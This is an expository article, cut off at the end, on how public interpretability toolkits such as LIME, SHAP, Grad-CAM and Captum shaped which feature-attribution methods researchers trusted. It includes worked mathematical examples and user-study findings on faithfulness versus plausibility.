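# How public interpretability toolkits shaped which explanation methods researchers trusted

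## Attribution methods and the software that runs them

Interpretability toolkits are free software packages that researchers use to find out why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. Most of the well-known ones run attribution methods, which score each part of an input, such as each pixel of a photograph or each word of a film review, for its contribution to a single prediction. A saliency map shows those scores as colors or shading over the input. For example, it might show one patch of lung in red on a chest X-ray, or shade the word "dull" dark in a film review.

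Dozens of these methods exist, and they can give different scores for the same model and input, so users have to choose. In *Saliency Cards*, Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2022) interviewed nine users, including radiologists and computational biologists, and found that they tended to choose methods by popularity or familiarity. A method's popularity may reflect its quality, but it may also reflect how early the method appeared in a package that saved users effort. Separating the two influences takes some knowledge of what the methods compute.

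### Faithful and plausible explanations

A model gives an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ with $d$ features a score $f(x)$ for one class. An attribution is a list of $d$ numbers, $(a_1, \dots, a_d)$, one for each feature. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that infinitely many lists would fit, because the list has $d$ unknowns and the model supplies only one prediction. Designers of attribution methods therefore add conditions, which they call axioms. Completeness requires the scores to add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, where $x'$ is a baseline, a reference input that stands for "feature absent". Sensitivity requires a non-zero score for a feature if changing that feature alone changes the prediction. These axioms rule out some lists, but a list that satisfies them can still be useless.

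Users want the list to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model computes, but what they can see at a glance is its plausibility, or how convincing it looks to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, called it dangerous to conflate the two. Their example is a text generator trained on human-written explanations to produce a reason for each of a model's decisions. The reasons will sound right because people wrote the originals, but nothing ties them to the model's computation.

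An explanation can also look implausible and be accurate. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* and used it to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, the explanation highlighted the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either topic. But "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class, so the explanation was probably close to the truth. A user who rejected it as implausible would have missed useful information about the classifier.

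In such cases, there is no known correct explanation to check the maps against. In the *Saliency Maps* chapter of his textbook on interpretable machine learning, Christoph Molnar ran several methods on a photograph of a dog beside a book. A network had classified the photograph as a greyhound with 35% probability. Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used methods, highlighted only the area of the book, and the picture doesn't show whether the method failed or the network did use the book. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) argued in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that judging maps by eye is also biased, because people favour methods whose maps match their expectations, possibly over methods that follow the network more closely. Researchers instead rely on indirect tests of faithfulness, which rest on different assumptions and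 can disagree. A recent thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

### Methods that use gradients

The oldest approach here is the plain gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight is a reasonable measure of its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to one particular image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it:

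$$f(x) \approx w^\top x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

The saliency of a pixel is then $|w_i|$ or, for a colour image, the largest such value across the three channels. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map.

The gradient measures how the output would respond to a tiny change in a feature, which differs from how much the feature contributed. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts capital in ten years as $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two investments. The gradient is $(1.05, 10)$, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if someone has put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, the first contributes more to the final capital, \$105,000 compared with \$10,000.

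Gradient times input answers the second question:

$$a_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes gradient × input as a first-order estimate of how setting the input to zero would change the output. The paper also describes the method's weakness in networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which are common. A ReLU outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise. When it outputs zero, its gradient is also zero, even if its being off matters to the prediction.

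Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. Let $R^{l+1}$ be the signal arriving at a ReLU from above and $x^l$ the value that entered the unit on the forward pass. The rule is

$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}(x^l > 0)\cdot \mathbf{1}(R^{l+1} > 0)\cdot R^{l+1}$$

Guided backpropagation passes a signal back through a ReLU only if the unit's input was positive and the signal itself is positive. Ordinary backpropagation has only the first condition. The second blocks every negative signal, which makes the pictures sharper. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) proposed the rule and noted that the result is no longer a true gradient. The rule also removes evidence against the class, so the map cannot show that some part of the image lowered the score.

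Grad-CAM stops the backward pass early, usually at the last convolutional layer, where the network holds a stack of coarse grids (feature maps) $A^k$ that still keep the layout of the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the class score $f$ over the $Z$ cells $p$ of each grid, and use the average as that grid's weight $\beta_k$ in the heatmap $H$:

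$$H = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \beta_k A^k\right), \qquad \beta_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{p} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_p}$$

The result is a small heatmap, 14 by 14 cells for the networks in the paper, which the software enlarges to the size of the image. The final ReLU removes negative values, so Grad-CAM too shows only support for the class. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged map by the output of guided backpropagation to recover fine detail.

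Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness by covering patches of 2,510 images, measuring how much the class score changed, and comparing the result with each method's map. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Even the higher correlation is weak, and covering patches is itself an attribution method whose output depends on patch size.

Integrated gradients deals with the flat-gradient problem by looking at more than one point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, move in a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and add up the gradients on the way:

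$$a_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\left(x' + \alpha(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In practice, software for integrated gradients replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. The scores satisfy completeness, meaning they add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a baseline. The user has to supply this baseline, typically a black image or, for text, an embedding of all zeros, and the choice can change the scores a good deal.

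SmoothGrad is an add-on to any of these. Raw gradients fluctuate sharply between nearly identical images, which gives speckled maps. Smilkov and colleagues, in *SmoothGrad* (2017), proposed making $N$ noisy copies of the input and averaging their maps:

$$a_{\text{smooth}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} a(x + g_n), \qquad g_n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

SmoothGrad suggested averaging the saliency maps from about 50 noisy copies of an image, with noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. The averaged maps look cleaner, but that is not evidence that they are more or less faithful to the model.

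### Methods that switch parts of the input off

LIME and SHAP do not need gradients, so they work on any model a user can query. LIME first divides the input into pieces that a person can recognise: words, or patches of similar pixels. It then makes many altered copies with random pieces removed (greyed out, in the case of images), runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple linear model $g$ to the results. Formally, the explanation minimises

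$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\left(f(z) - g(z')\right)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which pieces are present in the altered copy $z$, $D$ is a distance, $\pi_x$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and $\Omega$ caps the number of pieces in the explanation. The weights of $g$ are the attribution scores. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that no linear fit will be faithful if the model is highly nonlinear even near the input, and that no selection of patches can explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro". The method was also slow, taking around ten minutes per image for the large network they tried.

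SHAP borrows from game theory. Treat the features as players in a team and the prediction as the payout. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is its average contribution over all $d!$ orders in which the features could join. If $B_r$ is the set of features that join before $i$ in order $r$, then

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{r} \Big(v(B_r \cup \{i\}) - v(B_r)\Big)$$

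Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that among all methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature effects, only this one has three properties. The effects add up to the prediction, absent features get zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They also connected SHAP to LIME. With $M$ features, no penalty $\Omega$, and the weights

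$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

LIME's regression returns Shapley values exactly. With LIME's original weights, it does not.

The proof gave SHAP a claim to be the correct method, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorem takes $v$ as given. Most models cannot run with features missing, so the software has to fill the gaps, usually with values from a sample of other inputs, called the background data. The answer is therefore unique only for a particular choice of how to represent absent features.

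### Two small examples

The function $f = 3a - 2b$ has an output of $-1$ at the point $(1, 2)$. Its gradient is $(3, -2)$ everywhere, so gradient times input gives $(3 \times 1, -2 \times 2) = (3, -4)$. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives the same scores because the gradient is constant along the path. The scores sum to $-1$, as completeness requires.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients give different attributions for $f = \min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$, an example that Sundararajan and colleagues use in an equivalent form. The function rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so at $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from zero to $x = 2$. The gradient is 1 for the first half of that path and 0 for the rest, so the attribution is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, which is the function's entire output.

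| Method | $3a - 2b$ at $(1, 2)$ | $\min(x, 1)$ at $2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $(3, -2)$ | $0$ |
| SmoothGrad on the gradient, $\sigma = 0.4$ | $(3, -2)$ | about $0.006$ |
| Gradient times input | $(3, -4)$ | $0$ |
| Integrated gradients from zero | $(3, -4)$ | $1$ |
| Shapley value, zero for "absent" | $(3, -4)$ | $1$ |

SmoothGrad barely helps in the second case, because only about one noisy copy in 160 lands on the slope. Guided backpropagation's result depends on how the network implements the function. If the first function is a plain linear layer, guided backpropagation returns the gradient. If the network instead uses $\mathrm{ReLU}(3a) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2b)$, which is the same function for positive inputs, the rule blocks the negative signal and returns $(3, 0)$, so the explanation omits $b$.

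Ancona and colleagues proved more generally that gradient times input, integrated gradients and three related methods all give the same results when the model is linear. They also saw this agreement in a shallow network that rated film reviews and behaved almost linearly. But on Inception V3, a large image classifier, the gradient-based methods were poor even at identifying whether a feature pushed the score up or down. So someone who tries a toolkit on a simple model may conclude that the choice of method hardly matters.

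Even methods with strong theory behind them can disagree. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives $(1, 0)$, since $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the path. The Shapley value gives $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2})$, since neither input can raise the output alone. Both satisfy completeness because the attributions sum to 1, the change in output from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, conceded that preferring one result to the other is somewhat subjective.

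### The main toolkits

Some of these packages began as the code for a single paper, and later ones gathered many methods behind one interface. The main ones for images and text are:

- 2016: LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues at the University of Washington, for text, images and tables.
- 2016: Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju and colleagues at Virginia Tech and Georgia Tech, as public code with an online demo.
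- 2016: FeatureVis, from the Technical University of Munich, an early collection for image networks that came with *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016).
- 2017: SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee at the University of Washington, for any kind of model.
- 2017: DeepLIFT, a method that compares each unit's activation with its value on a reference input, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, released from Stanford with code and a video tutorial.
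- 2019: iNNvestigate, from Maximilian Alber and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin, with gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and others for image networks.
- 2019: Captum, from Facebook, a general library for models written in PyTorch.
- 2019: AllenNLP Interpret, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of California, Irvine, for language models.
- 2020: the Language Interpretability Tool, from Google, a visual interface for inspecting language models in a browser.

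### Three signs of trust

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished between users trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave sensibly once deployed. Trust in an explanation method is harder to define. Asking people whether they trust a heatmap mostly collects opinions, so it is better to observe whether they use a method, whether they use it without testing it, and whether they act on its output.

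Use is the easiest sign of trust to count, but also the weakest. In *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) compared ten explanation tools by their stars on GitHub, which hosts most of this software, and found that SHAP and LIME had the most. But giving a star takes one click, and someone who gives one may never run the code.

Using a method without testing it is a stronger sign of trust. A researcher who presents saliency maps as evidence about a model, but reports no check that the maps depend on the model at all, has assumed that the method is faithful. One such check is a randomization test, which scrambles the model's weights or training labels. Missing checks are an imperfect sign of trust, since researchers run some checks they never write up.

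Acting on the output is the strongest of the three, because a wrong explanation then has consequences. In an early case, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM maps suggested that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added male nurses and female doctors, and accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. The maps led them to a real problem, but the improvement does not show that the maps were faithful, since balancing the images would probably have helped whatever the maps had highlighted.

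## How packaging put some methods within easy reach

Writing an attribution method from its published description takes more work than you would expect from the formula. In *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, Alber (2019) gives a version of LIME for images that takes a little over 40 lines of Python, even with other packages handling the image segmentation and the regression. The programmer also has to make several decisions that someone using a toolkit can skip: how finely to cut up the image, what to put in place of the missing pieces, how many altered copies to make (Alber used 1,000), and how quickly a copy's weight should fall as it gets less like the original.

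### From a trained model to a plot

The steps for using a toolkit are much the same whichever method the user picks. The user passes in a trained model, or a function that calls one, and uses a second command to supply reference data if the method needs it. The user then gives an input and usually a class to explain, and gets back an array of scores, which a plotting function turns into a heatmap, a bar chart or shaded text. *Alibi Explain* (Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues, 2021) describes this pattern for Alibi, a toolkit from the company Seldon, where the commands are "fit" and "explain".

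Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* applies integrated gradients to a toy network in two main lines of code. One line creates an integrated-gradients object from the model, and the other applies it to the input. To try another method, the user changes the method's name in the code. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020), in *Captum*, present this as a benefit of the common interface, which makes methods easy to compare and swap. In the toy example, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both give the first feature a score of −0.59. GradientShap, which approximates SHAP values using noisy copies of the input, gives −0.15. Captum can also return an error estimate with each result, but it checks only whether the scores add up correctly. The estimate is small in both cases, so it doesn't help the user choose between −0.59 and −0.15.

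In OmniXAI, a toolkit from Salesforce, the user lists methods by short names such as "lime" and "shap", runs them with one command, and opens a dashboard of plots with another. *Welcome to OmniXAI’s documentation!* describes the toolkit's component for tabular data as one that "hides all the details behind the explainers".

Alber, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2018) were more cautious in *iNNvestigate neural networks!*. They avoided the words "explaining" and "interpreting" because of what they imply, and called the output an analysis for the user to interpret. They built the library because so few methods had reference implementations, which made it a major effort to compare methods systematically. A common interface can therefore encourage testing as well as casual use.

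Toolkits also save computing time. Captum splits large jobs into pieces that fit in memory and spreads them over several graphics processors (GPUs). When Kokhlikyan and colleagues timed this on VGG19, an image network, going from one GPU to eight cut integrated gradients with 2,990 steps from 42 seconds to 15, and removing features one at a time from 140 seconds to 22. Shared code is also probably less buggy than code that each research group writes for itself. Seldon's developers, for example, run automatic tests on every proposed change to Alibi. But such tests only check that the software implements the published method correctly, and a correctly computed score can still be unfaithful to the model.

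### What each method needs from the user

Methods differ a lot in how much of the model they need access to. The table draws mainly on Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* and the corresponding table by Klaise and colleagues.

| Method | What the user must have | Work per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | A prediction function; for tabular data, also training data | Many model runs (1,000 in Alber's example) |
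| KernelSHAP | A prediction function and background data | Many model runs |
| Gradient times input | Gradients | One forward and backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients and a baseline | One pass per step (32 in Alber's example) |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients and a convolutional layer | One forward and backward pass |
| Guided backpropagation | A network whose ReLUs the software can alter | One forward and backward pass |
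| TreeSHAP | The structure of the trees | One walk through each tree |
| Influence functions | The training data, gradients and second derivatives of the loss | Gradients for every training example |

LIME and KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that uses LIME's regression, need the least access to the model. They use only its prediction function, so they can explain even a model that runs on another company's servers. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted this generality so that people could compare very different models and explain future classifiers. KernelSHAP also needs background data, however, and LIME for tabular data uses the training set to decide how to alter each feature, as Geada, Teofili and colleagues (2021) point out in *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit*. LIME needs no training data for images and text.

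Gradient methods require access to the model itself but little programming. PyTorch and TensorFlow, the main software frameworks for neural networks, already compute gradients because training depends on them. Alber's code for gradient times input takes two short statements, so a toolkit saves the user little work on that method.

Guided backpropagation is harder to implement because the software has to find every ReLU in the network and change how the backward pass treats it. Alber notes that some methods of this kind don't work on some network structures. With iNNvestigate's machinery in place, the change takes only one extra ReLU. Packaging therefore removed far more work for guided backpropagation than for the plain gradient, which may have made the more elaborate method look like an equally natural choice.

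Influence functions need the most. They answer a different question, namely which training examples were responsible for a prediction. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate how giving a training example $z$ slightly more weight would change the loss $L$ on a test example $z_{\text{test}}$:

$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

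Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. With $n$ training examples and $p$ parameters, computing and inverting $H$ takes $O(np^2 + p^3)$ operations, too many for a network with millions of parameters. Koh and Liang avoided the inversion by estimating the product of $H^{-1}$ and the test gradient from $t$ randomly sampled training examples, repeated $r$ times. Scoring the whole training set then takes $O(np + rtp)$ operations. They checked the estimates on a classifier of handwritten digits by removing training examples and retraining, and the predicted and actual changes matched closely.

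Koh and Liang also thought the method was easy to program, since the user only has to specify the loss and the framework computes the rest. But someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't have its training data, which no interface can supply. Captum now offers a related method, TracIn, for users who have the data.

### How TreeSHAP made exact Shapley values cheap

SHAP's main obstacle was the amount of computation it required. A Shapley value depends on the model's output $v(S)$ for every possible set $S$ of present features, and $M$ features form $2^M$ sets. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced a way to avoid evaluating every set for models that add up the outputs of many decision trees.

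A decision tree offers a fairly natural way to leave features out. At a split on a feature in $S$, the method follows the branch the input takes. At a split on any other feature, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by its share of the training examples. Lundberg and colleagues illustrate this with a tree that predicts a disease risk of 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else, with equal numbers of training examples in all four groups. For a patient with both symptoms, the output is 20 when neither symptom is known, 40 when one is known, and 80 when both are known. Fever adds 20 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so fever and cough each have a Shapley value of 30.

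For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves each, repeating this for every set takes

$$O(TL2^M)$$

operations. TreeSHAP sends all the sets down the tree together. The Shapley formula weights sets by their size, so at each point on a path the algorithm records what proportion of the sets of each size would get that far. A path in a tree of depth $D$ involves at most $D$ features, which keeps the record short. At the leaf, the algorithm removes each feature from the record in turn to find that feature's contribution, which takes about $D$ steps for each of up to $D$ features. The total is

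$$O(TLD^2)$$

With $M = 100$ features and trees of depth $D = 10$, $2^M$ is about $10^{30}$ and $D^2$ is 100. Lundberg and colleagues could explain a prediction from a model with 1,000 such trees in 0.08 seconds.

The speed mattered most for explaining whole datasets. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) estimated that methods that treat the model as a black box would need almost two days of processor time to explain their kidney-disease data with acceptable accuracy, and more than three years to include the effects of pairs of features. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) later reduced TreeSHAP's computation per tree from $O(LD^2)$ to $O(LD)$, and *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) notes that another group reached the same bound, also in 2022.

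Users also got TreeSHAP without having to look for it, because developers merged it into XGBoost and LightGBM, two popular packages for training tree models. The abstract of *Linear TreeShap* attributes the popularity of Shapley values for tree models mainly to TreeSHAP. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but it is plausible because few people would have waited days for the same scores.

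Here convenience seems to have favoured a better method. The Saabas method, an earlier way to explain single predictions, follows the input down the tree and credits each change in the expected output to the feature at that split. In the fever example it gives fever 20 and cough 40. If the model is changed so that cough adds another 10 points of risk with or without fever, and the tree splits on cough first, cough matters more than before. Yet its Saabas score falls from 40 to 25, while its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35. Gain and split count, two importance scores that were already common in tree packages, can also fall when a feature matters more.

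None of this speeds up SHAP for the neural networks that process images and text. Computing exact Shapley values is intractable in general, so toolkits approximate them. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* states that GradientShap gives approximate SHAP values if the features are independent and the explanation model is linear between the input and the baseline. But neighbouring pixels or words are not independent. "SHAP" therefore refers to both an exact calculation for trees and much rougher ones for neural networks, and a user who has heard that SHAP is exact may not know which one the software is running.

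### LIME and SHAP inside later toolkits

Makers of later toolkits often reused existing code for LIME and SHAP. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2022) report in *AI Explainability 360* that IBM's toolkit of the same name took both methods from their creators' own libraries. Alibi's *Tree SHAP* documentation describes a version that builds on the original SHAP library. *TorchEsegeta* (2021) combined Captum, LIME, SHAP and several other packages into one framework for image models. Geada and colleagues wrote their own modified versions of LIME and SHAP, but they also built their toolkit around those two methods and one other.

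The next table compares six toolkits. DeepExplain is a library from Ancona and colleagues, and InterpretML comes from Microsoft. The entries for iNNvestigate come from its 2018 paper and those for Alibi from its 2021 paper, so both toolkits may offer more today. The DeepExplain entries combine the library's own description with its listing on ecosyste.ms. The InterpretML entries rely on a comparison that Salesforce, a competitor, published.

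| Method | iNNvestigate | DeepExplain | Captum | Alibi | InterpretML | OmniXAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| Gradient times input | – | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | yes |
| SmoothGrad | yes | – | yes | – | – | yes |
| Guided backpropagation | yes | – | yes | – | – | yes |
| Grad-CAM | – | – | yes | – | – | yes |
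| DeepLIFT | – | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| LIME | – | – | yes | – | yes | yes |
| SHAP or sampled Shapley values | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

SHAP and its relatives appear in five of the six toolkits, and so does integrated gradients. LIME appears in only three, so not every new library offered it, though AI Explainability 360, TorchEsegeta and Geada and colleagues' toolkit also include it.

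Toolkit developers have good commercial reasons to include a method whether or not it is faithful, because users expect it and the code already exists. A user who finds SHAP in five toolkits might mistake that for five expert endorsements. Salesforce advertises support for the "most popular explanation methods" and publishes a table comparing OmniXAI with six rivals method by method, in which a missing method would be marked with a cross.

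Inclusion in a toolkit also affects which methods researchers compare. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021) limited their survey, *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, mainly to recent methods with a usable and widely adopted implementation. This rule is sensible for people who have to run the experiments, but it gives researchers less chance to find out whether a method without good software is better. The survey's readers are therefore more likely to choose a method that was already popular.

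A user's framework narrowed the options further. iNNvestigate and DeepExplain were built on Keras and TensorFlow, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues justified Captum partly on the grounds that earlier toolkits supported PyTorch poorly. For a while, a researcher's choice of explanation method may have depended on a framework they had chosen for unrelated reasons.

### AI Explainability 360 as a comparison

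Packaging was not enough to make every method in AI Explainability 360 popular. IBM released the toolkit in August 2019 with documentation, tutorials and a web demonstration. Its ten methods are unusually varied. Besides LIME and SHAP, they include methods that learn short lists of rules, pick out representative examples, or find the smallest change that would alter a decision.

By 9 September 2021, users had downloaded the toolkit 26,218 times from PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, or roughly 35 times a day. It had 923 stars on GitHub. Those numbers are modest for a large company's product, and they suggest that good packaging doesn't guarantee wide use. They don't show which methods people used, and perhaps most users installed the toolkit for LIME and SHAP.

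The case studies say more about how a toolkit can shape what people want to know. A large financial institution asked IBM's researchers to train its data scientists, who brought four questions about their models:

- Which features matter most overall?
- Which features drove this particular decision?
- What is the smallest change that would alter it?
- Do similar inputs get the same decision?

The toolkit had a matching method for every question, including LIME and SHAP for the second. Arya and colleagues learned that the toolkit and its methods had inspired some of the questions. They count this as a success because it helped the client think about the problem, which seems fair. But it also makes the match between questions and methods weaker evidence that the toolkit met existing needs. A major financial regulator also consulted the researchers and hoped that some of the techniques could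 form a basis for future rules.

In another case, a company's IT division used the toolkit's contrastive method to explain a model that sorts customer complaints. The method identifies the features that must be present or absent for a prediction to hold. Experts found about 80% of its explanations of the model's mistakes reasonable, compared with 40% for an earlier approach that resembled LIME, and the division then built the method into its cloud management platform. So people do sometimes replace a familiar method when they can compare it with another. However, the experts judged only whether the explanations were plausible, and nobody reported whether the new ones were more faithful to the model.

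### The hardware lottery and the standardized package

*The Hardware Lottery* (2020), a paper from outside the interpretability literature, helps explain how tools steer research. In it, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that an idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of its time, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks, which made slow progress for decades until researchers began to run them on graphics chips designed for video games.

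Hooker's account fits the gradient methods well. Frameworks built for training already computed gradients quickly, so a method that needed one backward pass had an advantage over influence functions, which need second derivatives. The account fits LIME badly, because LIME became popular even though running a model a thousand times per explanation is a poor use of any hardware. Presumably users accepted this because the runs took time but hardly any effort. For explanation methods, fitting the user's workflow seems to have mattered more than suiting the hardware. TreeSHAP doesn't seem to fit Hooker's account either, since its developers removed the computational obstacle themselves.

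Joan Fujimura, a sociologist of science, studied why so many cancer researchers turned to molecular genetics in the 1980s. In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988) and later work, she argued that the theory of oncogenes, normal genes that can come to cause cancer, spread together with standard techniques for manipulating DNA. She called such a combination a standardized package. Researchers from different fields could adopt it without abandoning their own interests, and it gave them problems they could finish.

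SHAP fits Fujimura's account most closely. It combined a uniqueness theorem with software that ran on the models people already had, and a doctor or a bank could use it without following the proof. The financial institution's second question, about which features drove a decision, is an example of a problem that such a package makes manageable. Fujimura's account explains less about LIME, which has no comparable theorem.

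Her account also applies better to why researchers adopt a method than to why they keep using it. A cancer laboratory that had trained its staff in DNA techniques and bought the materials had a lot to lose by changing course, whereas a Captum user can change methods by editing one word. If people kept using a method after tests had exposed its faults, the effort of switching software can't be the main reason, at least within one toolkit. A more likely reason is the effort of finding out which method to switch to, because a common interface does little to reduce it.

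## Why users believed what the tools showed

Most users had no test for deciding which explanation method to believe, so they must have had other reasons for their belief. Studies of users suggest three: a tool's visualizations, its popularity, and the mathematical theory behind it. SHAP has all three, so we can't tell from its success which mattered most.

### Planted errors in a census dataset

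In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched data scientists use two public tools. They first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their everyday work. They then gave eleven participants a dataset, a trained model and an explanation tool, and looked at whether the participants noticed the same kinds of problem.

The data came from the 1994 US census, and the models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five participants used the SHAP package to explain a set of boosted decision trees. The other six used Microsoft's InterpretML to inspect a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one function per feature. Software can plot each function directly, so the plots show what the model computes, and if a GAM user missed a problem, the cause was not an unfaithful explanation.

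| Problem | What participants faced | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age set to 38, the average, for 10% of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Three different names for federal employees | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Two features that both recorded education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours sorted into four wide bands | 3 of 11 |
| Changes over time | A question about using the 1994 model today | 10 of 11 |
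| Difficulty of debugging | A question about improving the model from 20 of its mistakes | 8 of 11 |

Kaur and colleagues report that participants identified 2.5 of the six problems on average (the counts in the table give 2.6). This average overstates how well they found hidden faults, because the last two rows are closer to direct questions and most people got them right. For the four faults planted in the data, participants succeeded in 11 of 44 attempts, an average of one per person. The scoring was also generous, since any mention of confusion or suspicion counted as a success.

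Participants rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7, and in the explanations being reasonable at 5.0. One GAM user saw the spike at age 38 and concluded, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The plot had accurately shown a fault in the data, but the participant took the spike as a fact about income. A SHAP user also ran a statistical test on age, and the result agreed with SHAP. Both results came from the same corrupted data, so their agreement was weak evidence, but this user's confidence ratings were 7.

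By contrast, two participants made little use of the tools. One couldn't work out how SHAP calculated its scores and asked whether it was an interpretability tool at all. The study had no group working without a tool, so we can't tell whether the plots made people worse at finding faults. People might have missed even more without the plots.

### Plots with the wrong feature names

A plot might persuade people by what it shows or just by being there. Kaur and colleagues tried to separate these effects in a survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data, models and tools. About half saw the real plots. The others saw plots that looked just as professional, but with the feature names rearranged so that the features that contributed least appeared most important.

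Participants who saw the manipulated plots were less confident that the model was reasonable, and the GAM users among them were more sceptical than the SHAP users. This is good evidence that a chart alone doesn't convince users that a model is reasonable.

But the manipulation had no detectable effect on participants' confidence that the *explanations* were reasonable, or on how ready they thought the model was for deployment. Across all the groups, about two-thirds rated the model as more ready than not, and few people in any group voiced suspicions about the tools. Participants seem to have blamed the model for a fault in the explanation, roughly as you would expect from people who trusted the tool.

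Many users could not read the plots well. Only 5.6% accurately described what the score axis meant in the plots of single predictions, and 1.9% did so for each of the other two kinds of plot. Around half didn't understand the axis at all and often mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the data's labels.

People who answered more factual questions about the plots correctly were also more confident that they understood them (a correlation of 0.49), so their confidence had some basis. People who read the plots more accurately and those with more machine-learning experience were less willing to deploy the model. However, experience was only weakly correlated with lower confidence in the explanations (−0.17) and in the model (−0.27), and Kaur and colleagues had not planned those analyses in advance.

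Plots can also reduce trust. *Understanding Data Scientists’ use of Explainability and Interpretability tools* (Baghele, 2021) used a similar design at ING Bank, with interviews followed by observation of ten participants. Unclear plots had the most influence on their trust. They led people to fall back on intuition, but also made them suspicious of the explanations, the data and the model.

### Popularity and what it can vouch for

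Several participants in Kaur and colleagues' study treated a tool's public availability as a sign of quality. One SHAP user guessed that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Another said they did not fully understand SHAP values, but called the tool "a pretty popular tool" and assumed the developers had a reason for showing them.

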